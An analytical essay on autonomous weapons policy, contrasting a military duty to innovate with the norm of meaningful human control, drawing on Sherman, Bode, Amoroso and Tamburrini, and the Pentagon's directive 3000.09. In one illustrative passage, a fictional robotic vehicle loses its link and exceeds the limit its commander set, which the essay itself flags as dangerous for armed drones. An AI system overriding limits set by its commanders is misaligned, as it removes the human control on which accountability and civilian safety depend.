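# The military duty to keep innovating and human control of weapons

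## Norms, autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, can select and attack a target with no further human action. Governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about whether anyone should build such weapons. Many defence planners believe they have a duty to keep developing new military technology, because nobody knows what the next war will look like and a rival may get ahead. Many diplomats and campaigners believe that humans must keep control over the use of force. These two norms are largely compatible for most weapons, but they seem to conflict for autonomous ones.

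The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and have done so in a formal Group of Governmental Experts since 2017. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a rule.

To understand those talks, the political scientist Jeff Sherman (2022), in *Fighting in the Future Tense*, studied statements that governments, campaigners and experts made between 2012 and 2019. He concluded that a majority had come to believe autonomous weapons should stay under meaningful human control, though they could not agree on how to enforce it. Public opinion leaned the same way. He cites an Ipsos poll from January 2019 in which 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of lethal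 autonomous weapons. Sherman writes that many of the highest-ranking American officers also have deep reservations about these weapons, much like those of the diplomats.

His majority should be treated with some care, because it includes campaigners and experts as well as governments, and his reading stops in 2019. Endorsing human control also commits a government to much less than backing a ban does. About 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) counted 22 in November 2017, and none of the main developers was among them.

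States have continued to develop autonomous weapons. Bode and Huelss named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea and Russia among the developers, and the American effort has since grown considerably. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the officials in charge want the command to reach its first operating capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for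 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion.

None of this proves that the United States is building weapons that choose their own targets. The new command covers drones and robots generally, and a pilot can steer a drone remotely. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the country has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, though they have said it may have to develop them if its competitors do. A dispute in February and March 2026 is a better sign of what the Pentagon wants. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully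 autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. This suggests that the Pentagon wants at least the option of using the models for these purposes.

### What makes something a norm

Scholars of international relations give "norm" a narrower meaning than it has in everyday speech, where it can just mean what people usually do. Sherman takes his definition from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who wrote in 1998 that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, so the same act can be proper for a soldier and improper for a medic.

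Jurkovich (2019) argued in *What Isn't a Norm* that scholars had stretched the concept of a norm too far. Sherman draws on her for three features that a norm must have: a moral "ought", a specified actor to whom it applies, and a prescribed action, whether or not the actor performs it. "Commanders ought not to order attacks on civilians" has all three, whereas "Civilian lives are precious" carries moral weight but specifies no actor or action.

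In *What Isn't a Norm*, Jurkovich also distinguishes norms from conduct beyond the call of duty and from formal law. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades does something admirable, but nobody reproaches one who dives for cover. A treaty can bind a government even if its officers see nothing wrong with the banned weapon, and officers can feel bound without a treaty.

Because a norm can exist even when people disobey it, behaviour alone cannot establish which norms apply. A single American autonomous weapon would not show that no norm of human control applied to the United States, nor would a large research budget prove that there was a norm of innovation. The evidence has to come from how people justify what they do and what they blame others for doing. This evidence is hard to trust, since officials have every reason to sound principled.

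Bode and Huelss argue that scholars of norms look mostly at open debate and so miss how standards also form in practice, as people develop, test, train with and use a weapon. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, such as efficiency, which concern what suits an organisation's work. On Jurkovich's stricter test, a bare standard of efficiency would not count as a norm, because nobody is morally at fault for falling short of it. Whether innovation passes that test therefore depends largely on whether military planners regard it as a duty or merely as good practice.

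The concept rests on a contrast between acting from calculated interest, which means weighing each option's advantages and disadvantages, and acting from appropriateness, which means asking what a person or state in one's position ought to do. Sherman's example is Switzerland, which may well have the means to build lethal robots. He thinks it is highly unlikely to do so, because such weapons would not fit its strategic history or its view of itself as a neutral power. A Swiss government that reasoned purely from interest would work out what the robots would cost and which attackers they might deter, compare them with other ways of spending the money, and build them if they were the best option.

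Weighing the benefits and drawbacks might also lead Switzerland to reject the robots, since it has friendly neighbours. Swiss abstention could not by itself show which kind of reasoning lay behind it, and Sherman offers the case in a footnote, as a conjecture. The two explanations can be distinguished only when a state forgoes a weapon that would have benefited it, or builds one that would not.

### Autonomous weapons and the control loop

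Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Sherman and many others use the American one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), internal directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition depends on what the person does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. A simple gun that fires at whatever trips its sensor could count as autonomous, while an advanced missile that flies to a target a person chose would not. The definition also includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop, provided they need no further input to attack.

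The Department of Defense's reissued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) kept that wording with one small change, replacing "a human operator" with "an operator". The substance stayed the same because the glossary still defines an operator as a person. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In response, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth and described the January 2023 directive as still the core Pentagon policy. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so the 2023 wording, which was in force when Trump issued the order, may since have been replaced.

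Bondar and Mande want the new version to cover more. They argue that software that sorts sensor data and assigns targets to a fleet of drones can also select and engage targets, yet people still read the definition as if it covered only the drone or the munition. The British definition that Bode and Huelss quote requires a system capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", which is so demanding that it arguably excludes the weapons of the near future. Because definitions differ, two governments could both renounce autonomous weapons and mean different things by it.

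Specialists usually describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it.

A weapon with a human *in the loop* attacks only what a person has selected. Remotely piloted drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper work this way. A crew on the ground watches the video, chooses the target and releases the missile. The weapons the Pentagon calls "semi-autonomous" also have a human in the loop. They include missiles that guide themselves to a target an operator has picked.

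With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships, a last defence against incoming missiles, can operate this way. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires on an approaching object within seconds unless the crew intervenes. The Department of Defense exempts supervised defences of this kind from its extra senior-level review if they protect against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people.

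With the human *out of the loop*, nobody supervises the attack once the weapon is under way. Bode and Huelss cite the Israeli HAROP, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the strike. Its maker advertises that it can search for, identify and attack targets autonomously, but it has more than one mode of operation, so its owners may not use it that way. Bode and Huelss mention press reports that Azerbaijan used a HAROP in a deadly attack on a bus in April 2016, during the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. Whether that attack was autonomous would depend on the mode its operators had chosen.

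More recent evidence is also inconsistent. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Later in the same CSIS paper, they say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "fully autonomous" has a looser sense in the second.

The distinction between being in the loop and out of it is also less clear than the image suggests. If an officer sends a munition against one particular column of tanks, the column is a "specific target group" under the 2023 directive, and the weapon counts as semi-autonomous. If the officer sends the same munition to destroy any tank of a certain model that it meets in a valley, the weapon counts as autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group. The 2012 glossary had no entry for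 "specific target group", and Bode and Huelss complained that the whole distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons rested on a poorly defined idea of target selection.

The new entry helps, but a weapon's classification still depends as much on orders as on engineering. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the armed forces class some weapons as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy, even though those weapons can already operate with full autonomy. A change of policy would be enough to take the human out of the loop for these weapons.

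American policy does not require a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that the rules required a human to authorise every engagement at some point in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) states that he was wrong. The department requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. Weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

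### The two norms

The *innovation norm* is that defence professionals should keep developing new technology to gain or hold an advantage over possible future enemies. The *human control norm* is that states should not develop or use weapons whose lethal effects are outside meaningful human control.

This version of the innovation norm comes from Sherman's 2022 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which calls it the "innovation imperative norm". The formulation is his own and is not settled vocabulary. Others had written at length about why armed forces innovate; Sherman's contribution was to treat the habit as a norm that carries a moral duty. He says his colleagues usually look for norms in diplomatic negotiations, whereas he looked in defence ministries, think tanks and military academies. "Meaningful human control" is a more widely shared concept. Bode and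 Huelss already described it in 2018 as having gained currency, although governments and scholars differ over what makes control meaningful.

Sherman words the innovation norm more strongly, writing that national security professionals are ethically bound to develop *every* technological advantage. He concedes that no armed force literally does this. Both sides in the Cold War looked into a nuclear-powered cruise missile, for example, which he lists among the exotic projects that came to nothing. The milder version above is easier to defend, and it still has Jurkovich's three marks if planners really feel the "ought". The human control norm has them more clearly. Sherman regards it as an old standard applied to a new weapon, the standard being that law-abiding states should limit their arms to spare non-combatants and keep conflicts manageable.

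He argues that the two norms usually coexist, since engineers can work on a better radar without creating a diplomatic problem, but that autonomous weapons have produced a norm collision, a situation in which actors claim that two norms demand incompatible behaviour. States have the duty to keep control, while the professionals who serve them have the duty to innovate. An officer in a research office and a diplomat at the CCW can therefore work for the same government, do opposite things, and each believe that they are doing their job properly.

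## The case for putting human control first

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from campaigners. In 2013 Article 36, a British group named after a treaty clause that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful, began circulating papers that called for such control over individual attacks. The group wanted international law to require this control. The Pentagon's directive had already asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2012. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) calls this arguably the first official reference to human control.

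Many governments took up the campaigners' phrase. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini set out one of the more detailed accounts of it in 2021. They think its vagueness helped, because governments with different positions could all endorse it and discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

More wordings have since come into use. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. British policy uses "appropriate human oversight", and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UN expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These phrases could mean much the same thing or very different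 things, so the reasons for wanting control are a better guide to how much is needed.

### Why a person should decide

The legal argument rests on two rules of the law of war. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Supporters of human control say both rules depend on context that software handles badly. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his sheep or a fighter trying to surrender. The value of destroying a bridge depends on what the commander plans to do next, which no sensor on the weapon can detect. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that researchers have deliberately caused image-recognition software to classify a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. An enemy would also try to fool the software,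 and a person would be unlikely to make either mistake.

The best-known reply comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who suggested that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Engineers could program them to hold fire more readily, they would feel no fear or anger, and their more precise targeting might reduce the number of victims. This point is serious because frightened and angry soldiers do kill civilians. If machines killed fewer, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths. But Arkin also saw "daunting problems" in getting machines to tell targets apart.

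Greater precision also protects civilians less than it seems to, because a missile that lands within a metre of its aim point can still kill them if the software chose the wrong target, such as a school bus. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even a machine with a better average record than soldiers would make some mistakes that soldiers would not, so a person checking its choices would catch some of them. They also doubt that removing this person is compatible with the legal requirement that attackers take all feasible precautions. This check works only if the person has enough time and information to notice the error. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that people tend to trust a machine too much when their only role is to override it.

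Another argument for human control is that without it, an attack that would have been a crime if a person had chosen the target could leave nobody to punish. The Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition, can search an area for enemy radars for up to nine hours. Suppose a commander launches one over empty country, and several hours later the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital. If the munition attacks and kills patients, it is hard to say who is guilty. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and the commander may have had neither. The programmers and the manufacturer were even further from the decision.

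The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry disappears if commanders use such weapons only where they have good grounds to expect lawful results, and answer for using them without such grounds. Hepworth and colleagues similarly argue that someone is always responsible, because a chain of human decisions precedes every deployment. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply with a test from another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, giving an order would bring it about and not giving the order would prevent it. Nobody could honestly claim that kind of control over a nine-hour search of a changing battlefield. Making the state pay for all the damage would not close the responsibility gap either, because compensation serves a different purpose from punishment.

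Civilians also die in ordinary war without anyone having committed a crime, for example when a shell goes astray. The responsibility argument is therefore strong against weapons that search large areas for hours, but much weaker against one that searches a single field for two minutes.

The argument from dignity applies even to machines that make no mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that even in war a decision to kill must be compatible with recognising enemy soldiers as persons. When a machine launches the attack, he says, in a fundamental sense no one decides whether the target should live or die. Burri disagrees. She thinks a robot that follows its program does not disrespect its target, just as a lion does not disrespect the prey it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate.

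Artillery is a harder case for Sparrow. A gunner who shells a map square does not consider each person in it, and few people think this alone makes shelling wrong. A defender of the dignity argument can say that somebody decided to shell that place at that moment, but a commander who sends a munition to a small area for a short time has done something similar. The argument also has little bearing on weapons that shoot down missiles. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarises a similar distinction made by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and require human supervision, with a timely chance to intervene, for the rest.

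The last argument is about stability. In 2004 Jürgen Altmann warned that autonomous weapons "would create strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them" (quoted in Sauer 2021, *Stepping back from the brink*). If two such forces face each other, one side's software may classify a malfunction or a patrol as an attack and fire. The other side's software then responds to real fire, and the exchange can grow before anyone works out how it started. Each government also has a reason to fire first, because doing so may destroy the other's weapons.

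Military planners can answer that a force which waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine follows this reasoning, stating that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The planners may well be right about a government acting alone, since slowing its own weapons does not slow its enemy's. The stability argument is therefore mostly an argument for an agreement between rivals. It is also a forecast about battles between two autonomous forces, so it shares some of the uncertainty of the planners' forecasts.

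### Why a future advantage might not be enough

A defence planner could accept much of this and still say that losing a war would be worse. Supporters of human control have two answers.

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the arguments from law, responsibility and dignity as matters of duty that count for more here than predictions about consequences. The law of war already contains such duties. For example, an army may not shoot its prisoners to free their guards for the front, however badly it needs the troops. On this view, a promised advantage in a future war is the wrong kind of reason to let machines decide whom to kill.

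Sauer accepts that armed forces find the military value of autonomy hard to give up, but argues that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh it. One reason to agree with him is that an advantage lasts only until rivals build the same weapons. After that, neither side has gained much, and both face the danger of rapid escalation.

The comparison with prisoners works only if an autonomous attack is wrong in itself. Almost everyone agrees that shooting prisoners is wrong in itself, but people disagree about autonomous weapons, partly because the weapons might spare civilians. The claim of duty therefore depends heavily on the dignity argument, which is the most contested of the four. Sauer's version is easier to test against evidence, but the balance could differ between countries. A small state that expects a larger neighbour to overrun it might reasonably accept a risk of escalation that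 a secure state should not.

### Three readings of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single standard for all weapons. They think the Dutch government's approach is too loose, because it counts careful planning before launch as sufficient control and leaves the weapon free afterwards. A rule against all autonomy would be too strict, since it would forbid defences such as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, to which few people object. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

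1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after launch.

Their default is level 1 or 2 for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, depending on the weapon's task, where it operates and how it behaves. A purely defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles in orderly surroundings could operate at level 4. Level 3 might be enough for attacking enemy forces on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms are harder to predict, which favours level 1 or 2. They rule out level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice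 of target can reliably be traced to a person.

The history of the Brimstone, a British missile, suggests that some soldiers want this kind of control too. An early version could operate only autonomously, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser.

The scheme's main weakness is political. If exceptions need the consent of all states, as CCW decisions do, one government could block an exception that all the others consider harmless. Armed forces would then have good reason to reject the default too.

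The American standard is more permissive. Officials avoided the word "control" because it might suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. Firlej and Taeihagh quote the US delegation to the UN talks, which gave the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a system recommends. Such an operator controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through automation. The example shows that a human approval step can be worthless, but it gives no reason to think that judgement exercised weeks before an attack can replace a decision made at the time.

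Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish between *direct* control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, and *indirect* control, which is the confidence people can have in how it will perform. The directive relies mostly on indirect control. It requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and training for the people who will use the weapon. The Department of Defense says the directive aims to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. That aim addresses malfunctions, but the dignity argument applies just as much to a weapon that works perfectly.

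The directive's reviews by senior officials also start fairly late. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, said in 2023 that the reviews did not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still at that stage. A project can therefore gain money and supporters before anyone has to justify it under the directive. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles.

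The January 2023 revision changed little of substance. It incorporated the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and set up a senior-level oversight group. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the old text, including the "human judgment" clause. It also objected that the directive allows sales abroad, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control over the weapons.

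The standard's current status is uncertain because the update President Trump ordered in June may already be in force. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027, finished on 10 June, would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, Arms Control Today reports. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. It does not specify what human judgement would look like, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* appeared.

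The revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it, envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told reporters who asked about this that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the official's reply can both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the passage, NDTV reports, comes from a chapter on the future.

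A third approach would replace control with "meaningful human command". Devitt introduced the term in 2023 and modelled the idea on medicine, where patients can record in advance which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would study an autonomous weapon's behaviour in simulations, slowed down or sped up to a pace people can follow, and then authorise in advance particular actions for particular circumstances. Devitt leaves open whether such weapons can be predictable enough for this approach to meet legal and ethical concerns.

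Under mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, the commander sets the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this practice to machines. Their main objection to human control is that it needs a reliable radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed that armed forces want autonomy for.

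They illustrate the idea with a fictional robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message finally arrives.

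The story makes the idea clear but is weak evidence for it, because the writers decided that the vehicle would choose well. They use it to reclassify several principles of mission command, including commander's intent and disciplined initiative, as applicable to machines rather than only partly applicable. Yet they also write that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding of a shared task. Their criticism of human control also addresses a strict version that requires direct oversight and the ability to intervene, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow exceptions where less control is enough.

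### A drone that loses its link

An example makes the differences clearer. An armed drone is searching a valley for anti-aircraft vehicles, and its crew normally picks the target from the video. Jamming cuts the radio link before they choose one. A few minutes later, the software detects a vehicle that matches its target description.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would forbid the attack, because a person must choose the target and the crew cannot do so without a link. Levels 3 and 4 would not help, because approving or stopping an attack also requires a link. The drone would have to fly home or circle until the crew regained contact. This protects a civilian lorry that resembles a missile launcher, but it also lets an enemy with a good jammer keep every drone of this kind from attacking. States could agree on an exception for some such attacks, though a search of a whole valley would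 be a poor candidate.

Under the American directive, whether the drone may attack depends on how the Pentagon has approved it. If it counts as semi-autonomous, it must not attack, because it may engage only targets that an operator has selected. If it has passed the senior review as an autonomous weapon, it may attack, provided that the commander judged the valley, the type of target and the length of the search to be suitable. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that, under the 2012 text, weapons should be designed to ask for further input or break off when they cannot complete an attack in line with their operator's intentions. A drone without a link cannot ask for input, but it could still be acting in line with its operator's intention if that was to destroy any anti-aircraft vehicle in the valley.

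With meaningful human command, the answer would depend on the commander's orders. A commander could forbid any attack without a link, or authorise attacks on that type of vehicle until a set time. Hepworth and colleagues do not discuss such an attack, though they mean their idea to cover autonomous weapons. In their story, losing the link is a reason to give the machine *more* freedom, and the machine exceeds a limit that the commander had set. This is tolerable when the likely result of an error is a delay. A drone programmed to act in the same way could kill people whom its commander had meant to spare, and rejecting the decision afterwards would not undo their deaths.

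Much of the disagreement is about who may permit an attack without a human choice of target: states acting together, senior officials in one defence ministry, or the commander on the spot. For this drone, the reasons for human control favour requiring permission from above the commander, because the commander has not seen the target, civilians may have entered the valley since launch, and there are probably people in the vehicle. Those reasons would be much weaker if the drone were hunting uncrewed boats in an empty stretch of sea.

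### How far control is already a norm

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Ingvild Bode concludes that an explicit commitment to human control has become a "soft legal norm", a voluntary written commitment that falls short of a treaty obligation. She points to the guiding principles that the UN expert group adopted in 2019, the call to action from a 2023 summit in The Hague and an American political declaration of the same year. She adds that the commitment has a basis in binding law, because rules on accountability depend on somebody being in control.

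The documents set different standards for human control. The American declaration, for example, commits governments to having senior officials oversee the development and deployment of military AI, which is a weaker standard than having a person choose each target. By Jurkovich's test the norm is still incomplete, because states have largely agreed on the "ought" and the actor but not on the action.

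Bode argues that military practice has been filling this gap for decades. She examined public information on air defences, loitering munitions and software that helps commanders choose targets. People are still involved in using all three, but they often have too little time or understanding to exercise much control. Armed forces have come to treat this reduced role as appropriate. The standard fell gradually as states designed and used one system after another, though no government set out to lower it.

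She wants governments to choose the standard openly instead, starting by deciding what the people in the process are there to do. Participants in the international debate have given them at least five jobs: keeping somebody accountable, correcting the system's errors, stopping it in an emergency, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity. An operator with a few seconds to approve an attack could hardly do all five.

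## Why development continues: colliding norms or national interest

Several governments that say they support human control of weapons also fund weapons that could operate without it. Sherman attributes the American case to a second sense of duty. Defence professionals believe they ought to stay ahead of possible enemies, and they have come to think that this requires autonomous weapons. A simpler explanation is that states build what they expect to need, and that talk of duty only makes the decision sound better.

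Officials' reasons for developing the weapons affect what might change their minds. If they act from national interest, an agreement that rivals demonstrably kept would remove much of their reason to build the weapons. But if they feel a professional duty to stay ahead of any enemy who might one day appear, they could want to continue even if rivals kept such an agreement.

### From a general duty to a particular weapon

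In Sherman's account, two groups discussed the same technology largely apart from each other. At the CCW, diplomats, campaigners and robotics researchers asked whether responsible states should have such weapons. In the United States, officers, civilian officials, think tanks and the defence press asked how to keep a military lead. Each group arrived at a standard for people in its own position.

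The American standard grew out of a problem all military planners share. Weapons take years to develop, and nobody knows who the enemy will be when the weapons are ready. Sherman imagines a country that builds battleships instead of tanks because its rival is a naval power, then loses a war to a different neighbour that invades by land. States handle this uncertainty in different ways. Switzerland stays neutral, Costa Rica has demilitarised and Lithuania has joined an alliance. A rich industrial country can also try to invent better weapons than anyone else's, as the United States often has.

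This makes innovation sensible, but it does not make it a duty. Sherman bases the duty on the work of the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1957 that modern officers form a profession defined by its responsibility for the state's security. Officers learn this responsibility through academies, training and codes of ethics. An officer who neglects a promising weapon therefore fails in a professional duty, which is worse than making a poor investment.

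Sherman takes the idea that such standards cross borders from Mary Kaldor, a scholar of war and security. Armed forces that prepare to fight other states share a "geopolitical" culture, even when they are preparing to fight each other. The United States sets much of the standard because it has the most advanced forces, and other states copy it. Some buy advanced weapons for prestige, with little strategic need for them.

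This duty usually does not conflict with arms control. Sherman argues that autonomy was different because of the *strategic imaginary*, a picture of future threats that military institutions share and build into their plans, doctrine and weapons. He adapted the idea from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how whole societies imagine their future through science and technology.

In the American imaginary, the country is in a technological race with China that autonomy and AI will help to decide. "Imaginary" does not mean false here, and Sherman accepts that the threats may well turn out to be real. He adds that acting on this picture can help make it come true. Anyone who accepts both the picture and the general duty to innovate will conclude that the duty now requires autonomous weapons.

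Between 2012 and 2018 the Pentagon created organisations including the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Defense Innovation Board, the Army Futures Command and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to Sherman, their staff circulated ideas about how autonomous systems would fight, wrote guidelines when people raised concerns, and worked with industry to award contracts quickly.

He illustrates the gap between the two groups with a test and a film. In late 2016 the Strategic Capabilities Office had a pair of fighter jets release more than 100 small drones, called Perdix, which coordinated simulated missions without direct human control. The office's director, Will Roper, let the television programme *60 Minutes* film the test and told its reporter that autonomy was "going to change everything". About a year later the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of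 AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of similar drones murder senators and student activists. Both sides thought the technology would transform warfare, but Roper saw it as a way to defend a democracy, while the film-makers thought it could be used to destroy one.

In the last step of the explanation, the innovation norm crowds out the human control norm. In Sherman's account, American officials found ways around human control, and he identifies four arguments that helped them do so. He does not claim that they rejected human control.

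### Four answers to ethical objections

The four arguments became prominent late in the American discussion, when attention had moved from autonomous weapons to a wider race in AI.

Human-machine teaming is the idea that soldiers will fight alongside AI systems they can trust. It would meet the objection to weapons that choose their own targets if the person in the team always made that choice. But the term does not specify who does what, so a pilot who releases a drone that picks its own targets could also be described as part of a team.

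Officials also pointed to harmless uses of AI, such as scheduling maintenance, managing personnel and helping the department that looks after veterans. The armed forces do want AI for much more than weapons, but these other uses are irrelevant to whether a weapon should select the people it kills.

The claim that China and Russia would use AI in combat without moral qualms is harder to dismiss, because it can be true even if autonomous weapons are morally objectionable. But like the planners' argument about speed, it is a reason to seek an agreement with rivals as well as to build the weapons.

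Finally, officials said that AI would make weapons more precise. Sherman thinks the US military tends to equate precision with distinguishing fighters from civilians. They are different because a precise weapon can still hit the wrong target.

Sherman describes these arguments as hedges against moral objections. That description fits the argument about harmless uses, which changes the subject. The others are testable claims about people, rivals and machines, and an official could sincerely believe them. The arguments also suggest that the norm of human control carries some weight in the Pentagon, or at least among the people it wants to persuade, since otherwise nobody would need to answer the objections.

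The best evidence that Americans feel an actual duty comes from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the defence secretary. In its 2019 recommendations on the ethics of AI, the board acknowledged the international debate and then said that the Defense Department "has a duty to the American people and its allies" to preserve its technological advantage. This statement passes Jurkovich's test for a norm. However, the board was giving advice, and it described a duty to keep an advantage without saying that only autonomous weapons could do so.

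The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, went further. Its 2021 final report devoted a chapter to autonomous weapons, recommended that the United States develop and deploy them quickly and responsibly, and opposed a treaty to ban them. Sherman observes that the commission treated ethical concerns as risks. A planner can accept a risk if the benefit is large enough, but a moral limit is supposed to hold even then.

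Yet the commission accepted one such limit. It wanted the government to declare that AI would never control nuclear weapons, and to encourage Russia and China to do the same. So even strong supporters of autonomous weapons thought there was something the country should not build. This counts against Sherman's strongest wording of the innovation norm, which allows no exceptions.

### What the texts can show

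Sherman draws on three bodies of evidence. The first is the 878 UN statements and reports behind his finding about human control. The second consists of histories of American weapons development since 1939, together with original documents, which he reads for the story the US military tells about itself. The main lesson of that story is that offset strategies, which use superior technology to make up for a rival's strengths, have worked before and should work again.

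The third is a 13-year American discussion of autonomy that ended with the commission's report. Sherman divides it into three phases. At first, supporters gave only vague reasons for autonomous weapons. During President Obama's second term, the Third Offset Strategy moved autonomy to the top of the Pentagon's research priorities. In the last phase, under President Trump, officials increasingly described a race with China in AI.

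He analysed the UN and American discussions in much the same way. He looked for the documents that later speakers kept citing. He also examined the stories that people told about the future, noting who the heroes and villains were, what they wanted and how the conflict ended. Then he asked which ideas survived challenges and became common sense. He left out novels and films because he wanted to study people who could develop or restrict the weapons. He supplied a codebook and access to his sources so that others could check his reading.

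Texts are worth studying here because behaviour alone cannot establish a norm, and Sherman regarded autonomous weapons as too immature for their use to reveal much. Texts can show when a theme appeared, how it spread and which reasons speakers expected their audience to accept. They also support his finding that diplomats and defence officials described the same technology in very different terms.

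They cannot show that the stated reasons caused the decisions. Sherman says he is not attempting causal inference and only wants to understand how the collision works. But his central claim, that the collision accounts for American development, is causal.

The intended audience makes it harder to infer officials' motives from their public statements. During the last phase studied, the Pentagon needed AI experts from Silicon Valley, and ethics had become a source of tension with them. Officials therefore had a practical reason to publish ethical principles whether or not they felt bound by them. The Pentagon also pursued the Third Offset Strategy largely in public. Classified plans and private budget arguments might reveal different motives, but the study could not include them.

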